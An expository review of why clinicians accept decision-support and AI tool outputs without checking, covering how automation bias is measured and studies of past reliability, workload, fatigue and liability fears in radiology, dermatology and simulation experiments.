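# Why clinicians accept machine outputs without checking: past reliability, workload, fatigue and fear of liability

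## What uncritical acceptance means and how it is measured

Hospitals and general practices use software that gives clinicians findings, scores, draft text or recommendations about a patient, such as a drug interaction alert, a probability of sepsis, a reading of an electrocardiogram or a suggested diagnosis. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some learned associations from patient data. Here, *tool* means either kind, and *output* means whatever the tool gives the clinician. Clinicians sometimes act on a wrong output that they had the knowledge and the means to catch. The usual explanations are that this is more likely when the tool has mostly been right before, when clinicians have too little time, when they are tired, and when they fear a lawsuit if they decide against the tool.

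Suppose a doctor is working in an emergency department late in the evening, with a full waiting room. A sixty-year-old man with a cough has had a chest X-ray, and the tool that reads the X-rays labels his "normal". The doctor glances at the image, sees nothing that contradicts the label, and sends the man home. The X-ray shows a small opacity behind the heart that the same doctor would probably have found if the image had been unlabelled. *Verification* means looking at the evidence needed to tell whether an output is right. The doctor could have verified the label by searching the image region by region, comparing it with last year's X-ray, or phoning a radiologist. Deciding against the label would have been an *override*.

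Psychologists have two names for what may have gone wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes it as accepting the guidance and no longer looking for confirmation, perhaps also handing responsibility for the decision to the machine. *Automation complacency* is checking a tool too little because one believes it works well. The doctor's single glance fits both descriptions, and researchers had no very deep reason for studying the two separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) tried to combine them in one model based on attention.

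### When following the tool is reasonable

Suppose a tool reads 95 of 100 films correctly and a doctor working alone reads 85 correctly. A doctor who adopts every output without checking will repeat the tool's five errors but still read ten more films correctly than one who ignores it. A high rate of agreement with the tool therefore does not prove that a clinician was careless, and neither does following an output that turned out to be wrong.

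*Uncritical acceptance* therefore needs a narrower meaning: acting on an output with less checking than its chance of being wrong and the stakes warrant. One can put this roughly as an inequality. A check is worth making when

Checking a machine output is worthwhile when (chance that the output is wrong) × (chance that the check reveals the error) × (harm if the error stands) > (burden of the check).

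If 2 in 100 "normal" labels are wrong and a careful look finds half of those errors, a doctor who spends a minute on each look catches one error per 100 minutes of reading. Most people would think that time worth spending to catch a missed lung cancer, but not to catch a misplaced reminder about a routine vaccination. A doctor who doesn't check the reminder has good reason to rely on the tool, even when the reminder is wrong.

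Experimenters have two main ways to separate unreasonable acceptance from reasonable acceptance. They can plant wrong outputs among right ones and count how many of the wrong ones participants adopt, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms in an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They can also record the clinician's own judgement before showing the output, so that they can detect any later change. Many studies use both methods.

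Both methods have problems. Planted errors must be frequent for a short session to include enough of them, and a participant who notices several bad outputs in an hour may become warier than anyone would be on a ward. Recording a first judgement before showing the output also changes the task, because participants have then committed to an answer and have a position to defend. The doctor in the emergency department saw the label and the film together and never formed an unaided opinion.

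Much of the research does not separate correct from incorrect advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies in which health professionals used AI-based decision support. Only 13 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Of the 18 that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, 8 used simple agreement between clinician and tool as the measure.

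### What the measures count

The oldest measures classify mistakes by how they relate to the machine's output. A *commission error* is following an output that is wrong, for instance giving an anticoagulant because the machine printed "atrial fibrillation" over a normal rhythm. An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not flag it. The chest film error could be either, depending on the display. It is a commission error if the tool prints "normal" and the doctor acts on that, but an omission error if the tool merely draws no box on the image and the doctor takes that as reassurance. Two laboratories with slightly different displays could therefore classify the same lapse differently, even though the patient is equally badly off.

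Commission errors are easier to find than omission errors because the wrong output leaves a record. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted mistaken computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, with unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants following in 10%. This figure includes errors the tool did not cause, since some of those clinicians would have misread the tracing without it. A comparison group is even more necessary for omission errors, because clinicians miss things on unassisted films every day. Researchers can correct for this by giving the same cases to people without the tool and subtracting their error rate from that of people who used it.

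A *negative consultation* is a case in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the tool's output. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, and the patient would have been better off if the clinician had not seen the output. The negative-consultation rate misses cases in which a wrong output confirms a clinician's initial error, which a second look might otherwise have corrected. It also misses omissions that happen because the clinician never formed a first view. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. The same number of reversals can be a small share of all cases but a large share of those in which the tool was wrong and the clinician was initially right, which are the only cases where a negative consultation can occur.

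For judgements that come as numbers, such as a dose or a probability, researchers borrow a measure from the psychology of advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moves from the first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the tool's:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, the tool estimates 40%, and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight given to the tool's estimate is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A doctor who stays at 20% has a weight of 0, and one who moves to 40% has a weight of 1. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 2 used this measure.

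The weight is a finer measure than a count of switches because it registers a doctor who was half persuaded. But it is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the tool's, since the denominator is then zero, so cases of initial agreement drop out of the data. An average of 0.5 can mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half ignored the tool and half adopted its estimate. The weight also depends on the scale. A doctor who moves from 1% to 10% after seeing an output of 50% has a weight of 0.18 in percentage points but about 0.52 in log odds, which statisticians often prefer. Most importantly, the correct weight depends on the quality of the tool, so 0.5 is too low for an excellent tool and too high for a poor one.

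All these measures record clinicians' decisions, but none records whether the clinician opened the image, scrolled through it or read the earlier notes, even though uncritical acceptance is defined by whether the clinician checked. A doctor who checks an output carefully but is still misled by it can therefore be counted the same way as one who never looked.

### How large the effect is

For years, the standard sources on the size of the problem were two systematic reviews, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) on how often automation bias occurs and what affects it, and Lyell and Coiera (2017) on how it relates to the difficulty of verification. The figures often cited from this older literature are negative consultations in about 6–11% of cases, and a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision when decision support errs than when clinicians have no support. The second figure is a relative increase.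 If 20 clinicians in 100 would decide wrongly unaided, about 25 would do so with faulty support, so most would still not adopt the tool's error. Both figures are now dated, because they come mostly from earlier kinds of tools, and neither measures how doctors respond to fluent text with references attached.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to that. The study used a question-answering tool for dermatology that the team built on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight language model. The tool searches guidelines and a textbook before answering, and shows the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the tool's answer with its cited passages, rated whether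 each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes and not planted. Physicians did not learn from the invitation that there would be wrong answers, or during the session whether any answer had been right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. Within that gain, 110 decisions went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The paper also gives counts for the cases in which physician and tool disagreed, and from these one can work out the whole pattern:

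| Physician's first answer | Tool's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The 23 reversals are 3.1% of all decisions and 4.4% of those that began right. Both rates are below the older 6–11%, but the tool was wrong in only 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 44 of those the physician was already wrong. In the other 48, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 17 times, or 35%. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and the study's interval runs from about 22% to 49%. The other six reversals cannot be deference, because the tool's answer matched the physician's original right answer. A simple count of reversals therefore includes cases where physicians second-guessed themselves.

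In the bottom row, where the physician and the tool were both wrong, none of the 44 final decisions was correct. A negative-consultation rate leaves these cases out. The tool may have done no harm in them, since a physician with no new information would have had little reason to change the answer. But some physicians might have caught the error on a second reading if the tool had not confirmed it, or if it had indicated uncertainty. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because no group reconsidered its answers without the tool. For the same reason, some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the answer rather than from the tool.

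Physicians' judgments of the citations were closely associated with whether they kept their own answers. When they judged that at least one cited passage supported a wrong answer, 15 of 23 abandoned their own correct one. When they judged that no passage supported it, 2 of 25 did. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a citation can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not vary the citations experimentally. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those already partly persuaded by it may have judged the passages more favorably.

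The 17 cases are also hard to call uncritical acceptance because the procedure required every physician to judge every cited passage before revising anything, which is more checking than many clinicians would manage on a working day. Some of the physicians may have clicked through without reading, but others probably read the passage, found it on topic, and changed their minds in good faith. The study shows that when the tool is wrong, physicians give up right answers about a third of the time, even when they have to judge the evidence first. It did not measure how often they would do so without that requirement.

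The third row of the table shows the opposite error. In 61 decisions the physician was wrong, the tool was right, and the final answer was still wrong. These physicians missed more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, largely because the tool gave good advice far more often.

Radiologists in one experiment tended to make this second kind of mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest films from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist read some films with no other information and others with the patient's history, with probabilities from an AI model, or with both. The model, trained on about 224,000 chest films, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Even so, seeing its predictions did not improve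 their accuracy on average, while seeing the patient's history did.

The radiologists shifted their own probability estimates towards the model's predictions, but this did not always improve their readings. The model's help improved readings when its predictions were confident and worsened them when its predictions were uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, but made the readings of confident radiologists worse.

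To describe what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compare each reader with an ideal one who combines evidence by the rules of probability. In their model a radiologist's final belief, written as the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present, is

log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from own reading)

The ideal reader has b = d = 1. If b is larger than d, the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, which the paper calls automation bias. The data best fit the opposite case, automation neglect, in which b is smaller than d and the radiologist gives the AI too little weight.

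The results also fit a second mistake. The radiologist and the model look at the same film, so their opinions overlap, but the radiologists treated the model's prediction as independent evidence. In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint opacity and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. But much of that prediction comes from the opacity the radiologist has already taken into account, so it should only double the odds, to 1 to 2, or 33%. A radiologist who counts the opacity twice ends at even odds, or 50%. According to the paper's analysis, radiologists who only gave the AI too little weight would still do better with it than without it, but double counting can make a reading worse even when the AI's prediction is accurate.

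A group of clinicians can therefore underrate a tool on average and still follow it too far in particular cases, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. They also define automation bias differently. Agarwal and colleagues define it by the relative weights in the clinician's final belief, while most of the clinical literature defines it by whether the clinician stopped searching for evidence, which their equation has no term for. In their experiment, the model gave probabilities rather than a flat "normal", there was no time limit, and no patient's care depended on the answer. Accuracy meant agreement with the averaged opinion of five chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test. The result is good evidence against the idea that doctors defer to machines by default, but it is weak evidence about how a tired doctor at the end of a long list would use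 a tool that has been right for months.

### The four conditions

Statements about tired doctors accepting machine outputs are common in the medical literature. Challen and colleagues, for example, write that people using imperfect decision support are least likely to catch its errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks to do at once, and when they are at the end of their shift. These conditions correspond to past reliability, workload and fatigue, three of the four usually cited. In the paper's example, a normally dependable tool is given a case unlike those it was trained on and reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Challen and colleagues add that the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine calls a case normal.

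Challen and colleagues cite one source for both claims, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which covers research on automated and decision support systems in general rather than clinicians on shift. Its abstract says that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, which directly supports the part about concurrent tasks. Challen and colleagues also cite a clinical experiment nearby, on computer readings of electrocardiograms, but only as an example of automation bias. They cite no experiment that compared clinicians early and late in a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) also lists fatigue, alongside task overload, among the things that make complacency worse, but gives no reference. Such repetition can make a reasonable guess look like a finding. The three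 parts of Challen and colleagues' sentence need separate evidence, and some have much more of it than others.

The sentence leaves out fear of liability, which would work differently from the other three factors. Reliability, workload and fatigue are supposed to reduce checking. A doctor who is afraid of being sued may check the output, doubt it, and follow it anyway, expecting a court to be more lenient about a mistake made by following the tool than one made by overriding it. Whether a court would be more lenient depends on the *standard of care*, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. Fear can also reduce checking indirectly, because a doctor who has already decided not to override the tool has little reason to look for errors in its output. None of the measures described above can distinguish a doctor who doubted a wrong output but followed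 it out of fear from one who was careless, because the record shows only that the output was wrong and the clinician followed it.

Researchers have mostly studied factors other than past reliability, workload, fatigue and fear of liability. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, the most common factor was the clinician's expertise, in 34 of the 45 studies, followed by explanations attached to the output, in 19. Thirteen studies examined whether the advice was correct, and 11 examined the clinician's prior attitude to AI. One study imposed time limits. Fatigue and fear of liability are not among the factors the review discusses. The studies also reveal little about the effect of a tool's past reliability. Clinicians need time and feedback to learn a tool's track record, but only one study followed decisions over time, and none told clinicians how well they were doing. Two of the 45 studies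 took place in real clinical settings.

The review's inclusion rules partly explain these gaps. It included only studies of data-driven tools that were published from June 2013 to May 2025 and had at least 30 decision-makers. The minimum of 30 removed 222 papers at the last stage of screening. The rules also excluded older experiments with rule-based alerts, small laboratory studies, and work on mock jurors, who are not clinicians. Much of what is known about the four conditions comes from such studies.

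## Why a good track record reduces checking

Suppose the emergency doctor has worked with the X-ray tool for a year. In the first weeks, the doctor searched every film labelled "normal" region by region and nearly always agreed with the label. Each agreement lowered the doctor's estimate of how often the tool is wrong, after a search that had taken a minute or two and found nothing. By spring the doctor was searching only films that looked odd at first glance, and by autumn hardly any. The doctor heard of no harm as a result. Then the tool labels a film "normal" although it shows a small opacity behind the heart, where the doctor no longer habitually looks.

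Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the decline in checking as a feedback loop. Good advice raises trust, trust leads people to put less effort into checking, and if this does no visible harm, they put in even less. The more reliable the aid, the less often harm appears and the longer the loop runs. They also propose an opposing loop, which starts when the user sees the aid fail and which they expected to be much stronger. The experiments support some parts of this account better than others.

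### When less checking is safe

In symbols, the earlier rule for when a check is worth making is

p × h × L > c

L and c must be in the same unit, so suppose both are in minutes of a clinician's work. In an invented example, a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and clinicians would spend up to 500 minutes to prevent one error of this kind. Checking is then worthwhile whenever p is above 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. If the tool is wrong in 2% of such outputs, the doctor should check all of them, but should stop if a new version is wrong in only 0.3%. For a trivial error that clinicians would spend only 20 minutes to prevent, the threshold is 12.5%.

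A good track record is therefore a proper reason to check less. Whether patients gain depends on how far checking falls compared with the tool's error rate. If clinicians check a share v of the outputs, the share of all outputs that are uncaught errors is

p × (1 − v × h)

The table works this out for four invented cases, with h at 80% throughout.

| Outputs that are wrong (p) | Outputs checked (v) | Errors caught (v × h) | Uncaught errors, as a share of all outputs |
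|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 90% | 72% | 1.12% |
| 3% | 20% | 16% | 2.52% |

In the first two rows, a hospital replaces a poor tool with a good one, and its clinicians go from catching 72% of the errors to 16%. Patients are still safer, because uncaught errors fall from 2.8% to 0.84% of outputs. Measuring only the share of errors caught would miss this improvement. In the last two rows, the tool improves only slightly while checking falls just as far, and uncaught errors more than double. With this drop in checking, patients are safer only if the tool's error rate falls to less than a third of what it was.

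The formula assumes that clinicians are as likely to check a right output as a wrong one. In practice, they check outputs that look odd to them, which helps only if the tool's errors look odd. The formula also treats h as fixed, although a check can be anything from a glance to a careful search.

Clinicians also have to estimate p from experience, and they find fewer errors when they check less. In the last row of the table, a clinician finds an error in 3% × 20% × 80% = 0.48% of outputs, or about one in 208, while the tool is wrong in about one in 33. A clinician who takes the rate of errors found as the tool's error rate will underestimate it by a factor of about six. Dividing the errors found by the number of outputs checked would give 2.4%, which is much closer to the true rate, but the clinician would have to keep count of the checks. Short runs of success can also mislead, since a tool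 that is wrong one time in ten will still give 20 correct outputs in a row about 12% of the time.

### Watching a system that behaves the same way all the time

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993) claimed the first experimental evidence that complacency worsens performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report from the same laboratory (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992) appears to describe one of these experiments in detail.

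Twenty-four adults manually kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any pointer that drifted. There were 16 of these malfunctions every ten minutes. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

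For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the fourth block, it was catching over 80% of them, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up.

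The experimenters varied how steady the automation's reliability was, and that steadiness made the difference in monitoring. If the high and low subgroups were equal in size, average reliability was the same in both conditions, about 72%, so the result does not prove that reliable automation makes people careless. Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes did not monitor significantly better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, though the subgroups were small enough that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

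They explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. If that is right, people can stop watching a tool that isn't very good, as long as nothing gives them reason to change their minds. The simulation gave participants few such reasons, because a malfunction that both they and the automation missed corrected itself after ten seconds. Clinicians can also miss an error without finding out, since a patient whose small opacity goes unseen may turn up at another hospital two years later.

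The 1993 paper also included a condition in which participants only had to watch the gauges. They caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A steady record therefore did not reduce monitoring by itself, but it did when other tasks needed the same attention, as they usually do in a hospital.

Higher reliability may matter separately from steadiness. In a later experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared three reliability conditions after 30 or 60 minutes of training and found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. But even 87.5% reliability is far too low for an aircraft instrument, and a participant who has to step in twice every ten minutes is regularly reminded that the automation fails.

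Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, removed most of those reminders. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The studies also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure in three sessions. Monitoring was worse when the system was more reliable or the displays were more demanding, and it declined as participants gained experience with the system. Trust rose with reliability. Of the experiments described here, these give the most direct support for the claim that checking declines as correct outputs accumulate.

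It does not show that trust caused the decline. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to report the same two studies. It adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. Trust could have reduced their checking, but people who monitor badly also see fewer failures and so have less reason for distrust. An event that happens once in three sessions is also hard to spot because it is rare, whatever one thinks of the automation.

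### The first failure

A *first-failure effect* occurs when people miss an aid's error because it is the first they have met. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two kinds of first failure after a run of correct performance. The aid either gives wrong advice or gives none when it should have. The flight simulations tested missing advice. Manzey and colleagues tested wrong advice, which is closer to the situation of a clinician who reads a wrong diagnosis on a screen.

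Their participants were engineering students who ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Participants could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults, but the most complex ones required the participant to try an intervention and watch what happened. All participants had a long training session and passed a test on the faults. The aid was always right during practice, but the experimenters told participants it was not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

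In the first experiment, 42 students each used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair they took over, and 14 students worked without it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. The share was 36%, 43% or 50% depending on the version, but the differences were not significant. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard, and most of those who got it wrong with the aid would probably have got it right alone.

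Surprisingly, most of these 18 had not stopped checking. Over the three blocks with the aid, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the ones they needed to confirm a diagnosis. They also cut back most where checking was most laborious. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, and students with the most automated version were the most likely to skip the trial interventions. One would expect this pattern if people drop the checks with the highest c first.

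Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not match the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were looking at the numbers without taking them in, and ran a second experiment to test this.

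This time, all 88 students used the most automated version. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and for half of the students it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many students followed the critical wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
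| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 of 44 (about 20%) followed it, compared with 2 of 44 (4.5%) among those who had. Having seen one failure mattered much more than the length of the run of correct outputs, which made no significant difference. Among students with no earlier failure, the longer run was followed by fewer errors, though the whole experiment produced only 11 errors, too few to make much of that reversal. Still, the result does not support the idea that each further correct output makes people a little more careless.

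The students' trust and checking also changed differently over time. An early failure cut trust sharply, and Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Over four blocks, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%, and checking did not fall significantly with time in either group. A trust questionnaire would therefore have been a poor guide to who was checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that training should let users experience failures.

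Right after each student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had opened them, but 4 could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the necessary readings.

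In the formula, v hardly changed and h fell. A hospital log of how often doctors opened the X-ray before accepting the label would have shown these students as diligent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* argues that automation bias depends partly on attention, and not only on giving the machine's opinion too much weight. The result fits that argument, since only one of the 11 errors clearly came from a student weighing the evidence and siding with the machine. However, the second experiment's evidence for "looking but not seeing" comes from just four students, and people asked to recall a reading may reconstruct it from the diagnosis they have just accepted.

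The share of people who miss a tool's first failure varies widely. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments from the same line of work, in which 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed a wrong diagnosis. The figure for a particular hospital tool could fall inside or outside that range.

None of the people in these experiments was a clinician treating a patient. Manzey and colleagues point out that the effects of experience with a system normally develop over months and years, while laboratory experiments have to produce them in a few hours. These differences could bias the results in either direction. A doctor may see thousands of correct outputs before a serious error, which could make the effect stronger than it is after 20 diagnoses. But a doctor also knows much more about chest films than a student learns about nitrogen valves in an afternoon, and has a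 patient to worry about, which could make the effect weaker. The students were at least tested on faults they could recognise, immediately after a warning to check.

### The 70% threshold

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the health care safety trade publication PSQH, reports that people are less likely to question automation that they perceive as reliable at least 70% of the time. The article cites a 2007 paper by Campbell, Sittig and colleagues for this claim, but doesn't say what the users were doing, how anyone measured their perception of reliability, or how much less they checked above 70% than below it.

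The experiments give little reason to believe in such a threshold. Participants monitored about equally badly at the two constant reliability levels in the 1992 report, 56.25% and 87.5%, which lie on either side of 70%. They monitored well when the automation alternated between those levels, averaging about 72%. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose, in systems that were presumably already far above 70%.

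People can also underuse an aid that is right much more than 70% of the time. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid's sensitivity (d′) was 3, so it would be right about 93% of the time if it didn't lean towards either answer. Participants used it so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient models the researchers compared them with, and they were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. Similarly, the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an accurate model too little weight.

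A single threshold would also make poor advice, because the accuracy at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. In the invented example above, it was 99.5% for a serious error and 87.5% for a trivial one. A tool that is right 70% of the time falls below both, so a doctor should check all of its outputs. The more practical danger is that a hospital takes the 70% figure to mean that clinicians will look carefully at any less accurate tool, even though the participants whose automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions did not check it carefully.

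### Bias or a sensible use of attention

It is reasonable for people with limited attention to move it away from a system that rarely fails, and several of the results look like this. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment gave up readings that were merely useful and kept nearly all the necessary ones, which the researchers describe as optimising. Parasuraman and colleagues had told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, so those who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Participants watched the gauges well when they had no other task.

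*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes a more formal case. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind and finds the way with the lowest penalty. Applied to data that other researchers had published, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but improved over time. The paper treats this improvement as evidence against complacency, because growing complacency should have made them less efficient. In the model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, which conflicts with the simple rule that a lower p justifies less checking. The right amount of checking evidently depends on the penalties one assigns to attention and errors, so calling someone complacent requires a standard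 that most experiments never set.

Those who disagree can cite the group with varying reliability in the 1992 report. Its automation was equally reliable on average, but its members caught far more of the failures and did not perform significantly differently on the manual tasks. If the constant group had been dividing its attention sensibly, neglecting the gauges should have helped its members elsewhere, but no such gain appeared. With 24 participants, a small gain could have gone undetected. Still, it is hard to see why the best way to divide attention would depend on whether the automation's failure rate stayed constant or changed from block to block.

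The students who opened the right readings but failed to take them in are even harder to defend, because they made the effort to check and got no benefit from it. Someone who had decided that the aid was too good to need checking would have skipped the readings. These students seem to have kept up the routine they learned in training after it had stopped working as a check, and they probably believed that they were still checking.

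For a clinician, p also varies from patient to patient. A tool that is wrong in 1% of all films may be wrong in 20% of films from patients with an unusual spine or an old surgical scar. Under the rule, a doctor who has cut back checking because of the overall record should still check those films, because p is high there. None of these experiments tested whether people make that adjustment. The wrong diagnosis in the capsule looked exactly like the correct ones before it, and only the readings showed that this case was different.

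## How clinicians behave with tools they have learned to trust

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment much like the one with the space capsule, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings in breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

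The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for their experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
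| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was correct, a radiologist with five months' experience did about as well as one with ten years'. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got two or three of the 12 mammograms right on average, and the very experienced got five or six. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying them. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean unnecessary tests for a healthy woman.

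Some of this deference may have been reasonable. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. The system was right in 38 of the 50 cases. A beginner who would have done worse alone had good reason to rely on it, but someone with ten years of practice had less.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the ten correct cases as a way to make the simulated tool credible. They also made it seem more accurate than it was. A tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so a radiologist who took the first ten as a fair sample would have expected far fewer errors than the next 40 contained. Clinicians would be in the same position if their hospital installed a good tool that later got worse.

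However, every radiologist saw the ten correct cases first, so the experiment cannot show how much the good start contributed. The capsule experiment did include a group that saw an error early on, and that single failure made much more difference than the number of correct diagnoses.

Dratsch and colleagues also did not test the radiologists without the system. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore compares good advice with bad and does not show how much harm the bad advice did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right unaided, good advice helped them about as much as bad advice hurt them. The radiologists also read faster as the session went on, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Either growing trust or familiarity with the software could explain this.

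*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening at the start of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammogram experiment, although 30 readings per group are too few to be sure.

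In another experiment, Pesapane and colleagues varied when radiologists saw the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before reading the image. When they read the image first, they wrongly revised their reading towards the AI's in 61 of 180 (34%). Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues abandoned a similar share of their right answers (35%). Seeing the advice first cannot fully explain these errors, because many radiologists deferred to the AI even after forming their own view.

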